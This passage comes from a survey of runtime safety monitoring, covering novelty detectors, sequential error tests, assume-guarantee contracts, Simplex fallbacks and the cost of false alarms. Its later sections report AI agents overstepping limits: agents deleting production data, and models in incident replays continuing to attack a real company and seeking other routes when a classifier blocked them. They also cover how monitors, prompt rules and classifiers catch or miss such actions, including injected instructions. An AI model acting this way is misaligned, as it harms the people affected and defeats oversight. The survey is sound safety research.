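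These images had already fooled human annotators, and more than half show something closely related to the class they are labelled with, so the result is nearer to a worst case than an average one. It still matters for safety, because a classifier is likely to treat an unfamiliar input as familiar when it resembles a familiar one.

A more accurate classifier doesn't necessarily make a better detector. Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 detectors on 56 networks with the same design but different training. Detection improved with accuracy up to the level reached by the ordinary training method, then declined slightly among the most accurate networks. No detector was best on every network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that which detectors do well depends on how tightly a network clusters each class, which developers can measure without any unfamiliar data. A shortlist predicted from such measurements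 came 55 to 80 per cent closer to the best available detector's performance than the strongest fixed choice did.

Results for images may not carry over to other fields. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector developed using only familiar data had a median AUROC within 0.01 of 0.5, the score expected from random guessing. Declining to predict on flagged materials still achieved up to 37 per cent of the improvement possible with perfect flagging, but most unreliable predictions went unflagged.

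Benchmarks for detecting unfamiliar inputs can also rest on false assumptions. In *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), Balachandran describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, which is much worse than guessing. The supposedly unfamiliar documents were memos, which the network had seen in training, so the detector was right to rate them as familiar. When Balachandran retrained the network without memos, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Such mistakes in test sets are common enough to matter, and some older collections of "unfamiliar" images turned out to show mostly familiar objects.

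### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

An alarm about an unfamiliar input is useful mainly because the system may respond to it wrongly. An input can be unfamiliar without causing an error, and it can cause an error without being unfamiliar. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a classifier's scope as the inputs it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

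where f(x) is the classifier's answer and Ω(x) the correct one. Everything else is out of scope.

The experiments show that an image can be out of distribution but in scope, or in distribution but out of scope. Brightening the test images cut one classifier's accuracy from 94 to 80 per cent at the first step and to 38 per cent at the strongest. The brightened images were out of distribution, but at the first step the classifier still labelled most of them correctly, so those were in scope. A detector that rejected all the images at that step would have discarded four right answers for every wrong one. The same classifier also mislabelled 127 of its own 50,000 training images, and those 127 were out of scope even though it had been trained on them.

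A written operating domain is a boundary separate from both of these. Hodge and colleagues describe a traffic-sign reader in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the car's operational design domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may be unfamiliar to the model because few training images showed it. The model may also have failed to learn some other sign despite enough training examples.

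Guérin and colleagues then asked how much a perfect novelty detector would improve safety. They simulated one by using the true labels to reject every foreign input and accept every familiar one, in 54 combinations of test data and classifier. When the foreign images showed new kinds of object, which the classifier could not name correctly, the perfect detector still missed more than 7 per cent of all errors in most cases, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed more when the foreign images were altered or adversarial versions of familiar ones. Most real use involves fewer foreign images than these tests did, so familiar images would account for a larger share of the errors.

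Developers have labelled test data, so they can test directly whether a monitor catches the classifier's errors. Testing six monitors this way changed which one looked best. It also suggests a small improvement, which is to build monitors without the training examples that the classifier gets wrong. In one type of monitor, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 per cent with almost no loss of precision.

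Work on automatic aircraft landing applies the same idea to the model's internal features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the features the model relies on for its estimate are active, and discarding the estimate if they aren't. This matters because an image can look normal and produce a precise estimate even when the model hasn't detected the runway. The check requires prior evidence about which features the model relies on, and it won't detect errors that occur when the right features are active but the model uses them incorrectly.

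Errors can also appear as inconsistencies over time. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether objects vanish or change labels from one image to the next. Such a monitor could have flagged the changing labels in the Tempe crash without any information about jaywalkers.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that individual scores fail for the same reason. A classifier trained only on familiar classes learns what distinguishes those classes from one another. Its features and confidence can indicate whether an input produces unusual features or an uncertain label, but neither is the same as coming from another distribution.

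To measure how much a better score could help, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images, although a real detector would have no foreign images to train on. No score based on those features could remove the error that remained. On the hardest images it was still more than 5 per cent, even for a very large network trained on internet-scale data. The best practical detectors performed much worse than this classifier. Balachandran found a similar gap in 19 corrected settings, where a classifier that had seen foreign examples reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00 and no detector without them matched it. The network often contains much of the information needed, but a detector has to be built without knowing which features carry it.

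The obvious remedies have drawbacks. Developers can train a classifier to be uncertain about sample outliers. This improved detection on most benchmarks, but reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10 per cent. Developers can also add an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues did this with a network that recognised keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network then assigned bottles and cans to that class, but not hamsters and mice.

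The criticisms by Li and colleagues and by Guérin and colleagues have different implications. Li and colleagues see it as a defect that confidence falls on ambiguous familiar images. But this helps a monitor meant to catch errors, because a classifier is more likely to be wrong about an ambiguous image. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple confidence scores were the best at identifying misclassified familiar images. Before choosing a score, a developer therefore has to decide whether an alarm should signal an unfamiliar image or a likely error. The answer may differ between a hospital looking for new diseases and a car checking whether its pedestrian detector is reliable.

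### When detection can be learned

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a better algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs if it had enough familiar data, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends that work. The algorithm receives examples only from the familiar distribution. Detection is learnable if, for every permitted unfamiliar distribution, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest that any available classifier could achieve as the number of examples grows.

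Let α be the share of foreign inputs, R_in(h) the error of classifier h on familiar inputs and R_out(h) its error on foreign ones. Learnability requires that

min over h of [(1 − α)R_in(h) + αR_out(h)] = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out.

In words, one classifier must do as well on both kinds of input together as the best classifier for each kind does on that kind alone. This fails if the two distributions overlap. Suppose both place 20 per cent of their probability on the same images, in the same proportions. A classifier that accepts everything can be perfect on familiar inputs, and one that rejects everything is perfect on foreign inputs, so the right side is zero. But any single classifier will misclassify each shared image when it comes from one of the two sources. If half of all inputs are foreign, its error is at least 10 per cent.

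The 2024 paper proves that even without the overlap, detection can remain unlearnable for ordinary families of classifiers, including common neural networks, when there are infinitely many possible inputs. The examples always leave gaps between them, and an input in a gap could be either familiar or foreign and still be consistent with the examples. Detection becomes learnable under stronger conditions, for example when the familiar data can come from only finitely many distributions and, for each one, a single classifier is close to the best possible against all the permitted foreign distributions.

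Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) give a more hopeful answer in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and foreign inputs isn't enough to make detection learnable, even if the algorithm can use as many examples as it needs. But if every foreign input is more than some known distance τ from every possible familiar one, the detector can accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts a foreign input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples fill the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results for distributions whose density changes smoothly.

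The number of examples needed can be enormous, though. Covering the familiar region takes on the order of 100 examples if it is a square ten times as wide as τ, and on the order of 10²⁰ if it is a 20-dimensional cube of the same width. Detectors that measure distance between a network's features instead of between raw images have fewer dimensions to cover, but the network may have removed the gap, as it did between cats and dogs. The theorems rule out a detector that works against all foreign inputs, but not one that works against foreign inputs of a known kind, which is roughly the pattern in the benchmarks.

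### Watching the error rate over time

A developer can also monitor whether the system makes more mistakes than it used to, instead of judging single inputs. But repeating an ordinary statistical test every day makes a false alarm more likely. If each daily test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in two weeks is 51 per cent.

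Sequential tests let developers check a deployed model continuously. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas compare a lower bound on the model's current error rate with an upper bound on its original one. Their test raises an alarm only if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance the developer has chosen, so that harmless shifts don't trigger it. The lower bound remains valid under repeated checking, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a set limit.

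A simple test of this type works like a bet. Suppose a classifier was wrong 2 per cent of the time before deployment, and its developers will tolerate 5 per cent. They start a running score at 1, double it after every error, and multiply it by 0.947 (0.90/0.95) after every correct answer. While the true error rate is 5 per cent or less, the score doesn't grow on average. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville then implies that an alarm set to go off at 20 has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever going off falsely, however long the test runs. If the error rate is 10 per cent from the start of the test, a score growing at the average rate reaches 20 after about 145 outcomes, compared with about 31 if the error rate is 20 per cent.

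This version reacts slowly when the error rate rises late. After 1,000 outcomes at the original 2 per cent error rate, the score would typically be so low that it would take about 2,000 more outcomes at 10 per cent to raise the alarm. Developers can stop the score from falling below 1, which restores the speed but gives up the lifetime limit on false alarms.

The test also requires knowing which answers were wrong. If a hospital learns the true diagnosis three months later, the alarm comes three months late. If staff can check only one case in ten, getting 145 outcomes takes 1,450 cases. Staff must randomly choose which cases to check, because relying on complaints would overstate the error rate or miss mistakes that nobody notices.

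*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), by Salim Amoukou and colleagues, presents a way to detect harmful shifts when true outcomes never arrive. A second model predicts where the first is likely to be wrong, and those predictions replace the missing outcomes. The method kept false alarms under control in their experiments, but it depends on the second model's predictions remaining informative after the shift. It would miss a change like the office's new rule about half-full cans unless someone checked some answers against that rule.

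### Failure detectors for robots

Robot failures often develop over many steps, which gives a detector time to act. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), Chen Xu and colleagues compute a score at each step from the robot's observations and planned actions. They use conformal prediction to set the threshold for flagging a failure from successful runs alone.

In the simplest version, developers record the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and use the largest of these as the threshold. If the next successful run is drawn from the same conditions, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20. This guarantee doesn't cover how many failures the detector catches. It also no longer holds in a new kitchen, a common reason for wanting a detector, because even successful runs may look different there.

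Unfamiliar surroundings don't always make a robot fail. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), by Ralf Römer and colleagues, therefore proposes a detector that raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's proposed movements are also highly uncertain. In *SAFE* (2025), Qiao Gu and colleagues instead train a detector on the internal features of vision-language-action models during successful and failed runs, then test it on tasks it has not seen. This training requires examples of failure, which are easier to collect in a simulator or with a robot arm than with a car.

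A robot can also fail by moving steadily towards the wrong object. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), by Christopher Agia and colleagues, combines a check for erratic changes of plan with a vision-language model that assesses from video whether the task is progressing. Together, the two methods caught 18 per cent more failures than either did alone.

The base-rate problem is milder here because robots fail often. In a hypothetical example, a robot fails in 40 per cent of runs in altered surroundings, and a detector catches 80 per cent of failures but also raises false alarms in 5 per cent of successful runs. About 91 per cent of its alarms are then correct. If better training reduces failures to 1 per cent of runs, only about 14 per cent of the same detector's alarms are correct.

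### Familiar parts in a misleading arrangement

A scene can mislead a system even when every object in it is familiar. In a widely shared video from 2021, a Tesla followed a truck loaded with unlit traffic lights, and its display showed traffic lights appearing in the road ahead. The car correctly recognised the lights but relied on the false assumption that a traffic light controls the road where it is seen. A familiarity score based on each object's appearance would probably not fall, since trucks and traffic lights are both common in driving data.

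In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023), Amine Elhafsi and colleagues proposed using language models to detect scenes that could make a vehicle behave wrongly. An object detector lists the objects in the camera image, a program turns the list into text, and a language model checks the text for anything that could cause an error. The researchers tested this in a driving simulator with billboards showing stop signs and trucks carrying traffic lights. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about trucks, cargo and advertising, so they can draw on knowledge that is missing from the driving data.

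The language model can use only what the description contains. If the list includes "truck" and "traffic light" but omits that one is on top of the other, the scene seems ordinary. A model that receives the image directly avoids this loss, but it can still misinterpret how the objects are arranged. Asking a model for possible problems can also produce false alarms, because something could go wrong on almost any street.

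A car also can't wait several seconds for a language model to write out its reasoning. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), Rohan Sinha and colleagues therefore use two stages. A fast check converts a description of the scene into a list of numbers and compares it with those of normal scenes. Only scenes that look unusual go to a slower language model, which reasons about whether they are dangerous. The fast check detected anomalies better than much larger GPT models that were asked to reason about each scene, but it again depends on a score, a threshold and a set of scenes that somebody has to choose as normal.

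## Checking assumptions during operation and choosing a safe response

Engineers can write each assumption as a condition and test it while the system runs. If a delivery robot fails the check "the latest position reading is less than half a second old", its operator knows that the reading is too old, whereas a low familiarity score wouldn't identify the problem. Designers can also choose a response to each failed check in advance.

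*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) defines an assumption as a condition that must hold for a proof about a model of a system to apply to the real system. One controller in the survey is provably safe as long as no more than k of any m consecutive sensor readings go missing. A program can detect when this proof stops applying by counting the missing readings.

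Many assumptions are never checked during operation because nobody writes them down. The survey collected and labelled 423 assumptions from 104 research papers, and only 8.5 per cent of the labels concerned sensing or perception. Many of the proofs in those papers apparently assume accurate sensors without stating it.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

An assume-guarantee contract pairs an assumption A about a component's surroundings with a guarantee G about what the component does. A component meets the contract if, in every run,

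A → G (if A holds, then G holds).

If a contract's assumption (A) is false, the component meets the contract whatever it does. Suppose a contract for Ariane 5's alignment code had assumed that the horizontal bias never exceeds 32,767 and guaranteed a correct conversion. The code would have met that contract even on the flight where the bias exceeded that limit and the rocket was destroyed. Somebody therefore has to check the assumption as well as the guarantee (G).

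When engineers connect components, each one's guarantee has to satisfy the next one's assumption. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend that a perception component report "unknown" when its own assumptions fail, so that the planner doesn't treat a guess as a fact.

Contracts also work for software agents. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a program outside the language model that records the agent's tool calls and tests each new one before it runs. The program distinguishes a failed assumption, such as a refund service that supplies no valid authorisation, from a broken guarantee, such as an attempt to refund $50 when the limit is $42. It can block the call, replace it with a safer one or refer it to a person, and it reports to the model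 which contract was involved. Testing before the call matters because hiding a tool's output afterwards doesn't undo what the tool did.

An operating-limit monitor applies the same idea to a written operating domain. For the airport shuttle described earlier, it would check the rain gauge reading against the limit of 2.5 millimetres an hour and the shuttle's position against the map. Hodge and colleagues add that developers need a plan for each alert, covering what to do immediately, how to judge the alert's impact and how to fix the cause.

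Some assumptions can't be checked directly. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2016) points out that a program can test the data it receives but not the surroundings the contract describes, so some violations go undetected. At Three Mile Island, a program reading the indicator could have confirmed that the control system had signalled the valve to close, but not that the valve had closed.

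Some conditions are easy to check during operation, even though proving in advance that they will always hold is infeasible. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) derives such a condition on a neural network's outputs that is enough to keep the whole system safe. A monitor can test each output against this condition as it arrives.

### Example: a change to a database

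Suppose a user asks a software agent to delete duplicate customer records from a test database, and expects about 40 of them. The agent's assumptions could become these checks:

| Assumption | Check before deleting | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| This is the test database | The newest customer in the live app does not appear here | Block all changes and tell the user |
| Someone can restore the data | Today's backup, stored under a separate account, loads into an empty database with the right number of records | Make a new backup and repeat the check |
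| The command matches only the duplicates | A search with the same conditions finds no more than 50 records | Show the user the list and wait |
| No other program needs these records | The log shows that no other program has read them this week | Ask the owner of that program |
| The user may delete customer records | The access system lists this permission | Refer the request to the database's owner |

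The limit of 50 records applies to the agent's own command, so in a contract it would be part of the guarantee. The other conditions describe the agent's surroundings and belong in the assumption.

A separate program should run the checks, because an agent that has misread one output may misread the next. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can make the same mistake.

A check shows only what was true when it ran. If the agent deletes the records ten minutes later, someone may have connected it to a different database in the meantime. Many databases can keep a change provisional until a program confirms it, so the program can count the deleted records first and cancel the deletion if there are 4,000.

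The checks can be wrong too. If the live app is slow to save new customers, the newest one may be missing from the live database as well, and the check would pass there. A safer check requires positive evidence, such as a marker that developers put only in test databases. A missing or unreadable marker then blocks the deletion. This causes some needless delays, but an error in the check is less likely to lead to data loss.

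### The Simplex design

Detecting a false assumption helps only if a safe action is still available. The Simplex design is a way to keep one available. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts:

- The main controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. It can be a neural network or a human pilot.
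- The backup controller does less but is simple enough to verify. It may only brake.
- The monitor decides which of them is in control.

The monitor can't wait until the system breaks a limit. In an example by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. If d is the distance to the wall, v the speed, a the strongest braking available and τ the delay before the brakes act, the car can still stop only if

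d ≥ vτ + v²/(2a).

A car travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h), with a half-second delay and braking of 8 m/s², needs 35 metres to stop: 10 during the delay and 25 while braking. The monitor has to switch to braking at least 35 metres from the wall, while everything still looks normal. In Tempe, Uber's software detected an emergency about 22 metres before impact. At the car's speed, even immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have taken about 27 metres to stop it.

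Few systems have such a simple formula. Hobbs and colleagues describe a monitor that instead runs a short simulation at each time step:

1. Predict where the main controller's next command would take the system.
2. Simulate the backup controller from there.
3. If the simulated path breaks no limit and ends somewhere the system can safely remain, carry out the main controller's command.
4. Otherwise, carry out the backup controller's command.

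Each command that passes the test leaves the system with a recovery path that the monitor has already checked. If the next command fails, the system can still take that path, provided the simulation is accurate.

Engineers don't always have to prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks at run time. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes produced unsafe commands, but the design still provably prevented collisions.

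Moving obstacles make the switching rule harder to design. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) computes all the positions that a car and its opponents could reach, and switches to the backup if the car's positions overlap with an opponent's. If the monitor allows for every possible movement in heavy traffic, the positions will overlap almost constantly and the car will barely move. Ruling out unlikely movements adds the assumption that they won't happen.

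*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) derives each component's switching rule from what the component assumes about its environment. Zheng and colleagues distinguish a single unsafe command, which a monitor can reject while the main controller stays in control, from a failed assumption, which may require a full switch to the backup.

A software agent's last chance to recover from a false assumption is often just before a tool call. It has to check before an irreversible deletion because it can't stop partway through. Railway's customers had 48 hours to undo deletions made on its website, but the route the PocketOS agent used gave them no such period.

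#### A fallback for fighter pilots

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS has the structure of a Simplex design, with the pilot as the main controller.

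Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not act while the aircraft is refuelling in the air, landing, or flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. It must also stay off if equipment it relies on has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, for example, it could roll the aircraft upside down and "pull up" into the ground.

### The assumptions behind each fallback

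Even emergency braking relies on an assumption about the road. Suppose the monitor in the earlier example switches to emergency braking 35 metres from the wall, but the road is wet and the car can decelerate at only 4 m/s². The car travels 10 metres before the brakes act and then hits the wall at about 51 km/h. Engineers can plan for the wet road by switching at 60 metres, but on dry days the monitor will then intervene much earlier than necessary.

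**Stopping** works only if the system can safely stay in its current state. A parked car usually can, but Cruise's robotaxi pulled over with a woman underneath because its software treated the space under the car as empty. An aeroplane has to keep moving, so its backup may be to circle in clear airspace. Freezing the controls of the chemical reactor in Leveson's example was dangerous because the reaction continued. A software agent that stops halfway through a set of related changes may leave a database unusable.

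**Slowing** can make a false assumption true again. Suppose a shuttle brakes at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay. If its camera detects pedestrians 40 metres away, the shuttle can stop for them from 69 km/h. If fog halves that range, it has to slow to 46 km/h. This works only if the monitor detects the change in range and drivers behind the shuttle notice it in time to brake. A software agent can slow down by deleting ten records and checking the result before it continues.

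**Asking a person** assumes that someone will answer in time and knows more than the system does. Waymo's remote workers fell behind during the San Francisco power cut because so many cars asked for help at once. The same can happen with agents. If 300 agents each ask six questions an hour and each answer takes two minutes, the company needs 60 people answering full time. The people answering also need the right information. Grigorev approved the command that deleted his course platform because he didn't know that the agent had restored the production file.

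**Handing over control** demands more of the person, who has to understand the situation and act immediately. A car at 20 metres a second covers 100 metres in the five seconds it may take a distracted operator to look up and react, so it needs a backup that can keep it safe until the person is ready. If that backup can also bring the car to a safe stop, the handover may be unnecessary. Auto GCAS transfers control the other way, taking over from a pilot who can't act.

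Returning control to the main controller raises the same problem. Auto GCAS returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear of the ground. This is reasonable if the pilot was distracted, but an unconscious pilot may need the system to intervene again. Other systems keep control until a person has investigated. This avoids rapid switching, but the system stays in its limited mode for longer.

### Reminders, exits and retraining

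Anthropic's replays of its 2026 incidents give some evidence about what makes a language model stop. In one incident, a reminder of scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it came last, but in only 40 per cent when three turns of the model's own activity followed it. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

A rule in the opening prompt is therefore a weak safeguard for a task with a thousand steps. The program that runs the agent could repeat the rule just before each risky command. It is unclear how long this would work, since a model may give less weight to a sentence it has already read a hundred times. Mythos 5 also continued in 10 per cent of replays under the best conditions, so the program still needs to be able to block risky commands.

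Letting the model stop without penalty if it gave a valid justification, as described earlier, also helped. The research model gave up in every replay when it had this option soon after its target went down, but less than half the time when it was already reasoning about whether the internet was real. The offer seems to work best before the model starts looking for another way to finish.

An exit command also depends on assumptions. The command has to work, which it did not for the early version of Opus 4.6 that repeatedly tried to end its session. The model also has to recognise that the task is impossible, which is fairly easy when a target goes down but much harder when the target still responds after 1,800 failed attempts.

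In its retraining experiment, Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and trained a copy with a wider range of tasks designed to teach a model to respect boundaries. These tasks included the impossible ones mentioned earlier, which reward a model only for accepting failure. The average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The released Mythos 5, which started from the same point, scored about 4.1.

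This is encouraging, but the scores come from simulated scenarios graded by another model, and they measure reasoning rather than attacks. The released version's rewards also discouraged unnecessary questions, which may partly explain the difference. Anthropic had feared that such tasks were particularly responsible for making the model lazy, but it no longer thinks so.

Blocking an action doesn't require the model's cooperation. Anthropic ran the records through the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each proposed action and can block it. The classifier would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's. In a few replays that continued after a block, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. But the classifier would have blocked only 7 per cent of the research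 model's actions, possibly because they looked like a normal hacking exercise, which the classifier was instructed to allow.

### The cost of stopping too often

When a lift's door sensor raises a false alarm, the doors reopen and people wait a few seconds, so designers can make the sensor very sensitive. In a fighter aircraft, an unnecessary manoeuvre interrupts the mission and startles the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

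In 1995, researchers tested how late the system should act by having pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Based on the results, the designers don't count an intervention as a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before recovery becomes impossible.

A system that waits longer before intervening can save more lives if pilots are then more willing to leave it on. Suppose a version that intervenes early would prevent 90 per cent of crashes if it were always on, but annoys pilots so much that they turn it off half the time. It would prevent 45 per cent of crashes. A version that waits longer and prevents 80 per cent would do better if pilots always left it on.

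The detector in the previous section's first example raised about five false alarms for every correct one. Stopping at every alarm is worthwhile only if stopping at a correct one prevents, on average, more than about five times the harm that a needless stop causes. That is easily true if stopping delays a deletion by a minute while a person reads a list, but it may not be if stopping leaves a robotaxi blocking a junction.

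Xiao and colleagues measured this trade-off for customer-service agents in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The table shows how often the agent completed requests that the company's rules permitted and how often the system correctly blocked requests that the rules prohibited.

| Safeguard | Permitted requests completed (%) | Prohibited requests blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 32 |
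| Rules in the prompt | 64 | 94 |
| Another language model judges each call | 24 | 98 |
| Contracts checked by a program | 90 | 98 |

The judge was as safe as the contracts but blocked so much legitimate work that the agent was nearly useless. The agent with rules in its prompt became more cautious as rules were added. On tasks with ten or more rules, it completed only 18 per cent of permitted requests, while the agent under contracts completed at least 77 per cent.

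The test suits contracts unusually well because the benchmark supplies explicit rules that a program can check. Contracts did less well where the danger wasn't visible in a tool call. In a separate test with malicious instructions hidden in emails and web pages, most of the attacks that got past the contracts led to no malicious tool call. Some distracted the agent from its task or changed what it wrote to the user.

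A system can respond to a weak warning with a minor interruption and keep more disruptive responses for stronger evidence. If the database agent's search finds 60 duplicates instead of 40, the agent can show the user the list. If the search returns the newest live customer, the agent should lose permission to change anything. Auto GCAS lets pilots choose a setting with smaller safety margins for flying close to the ground, which gives them less protection but fewer needless interventions.
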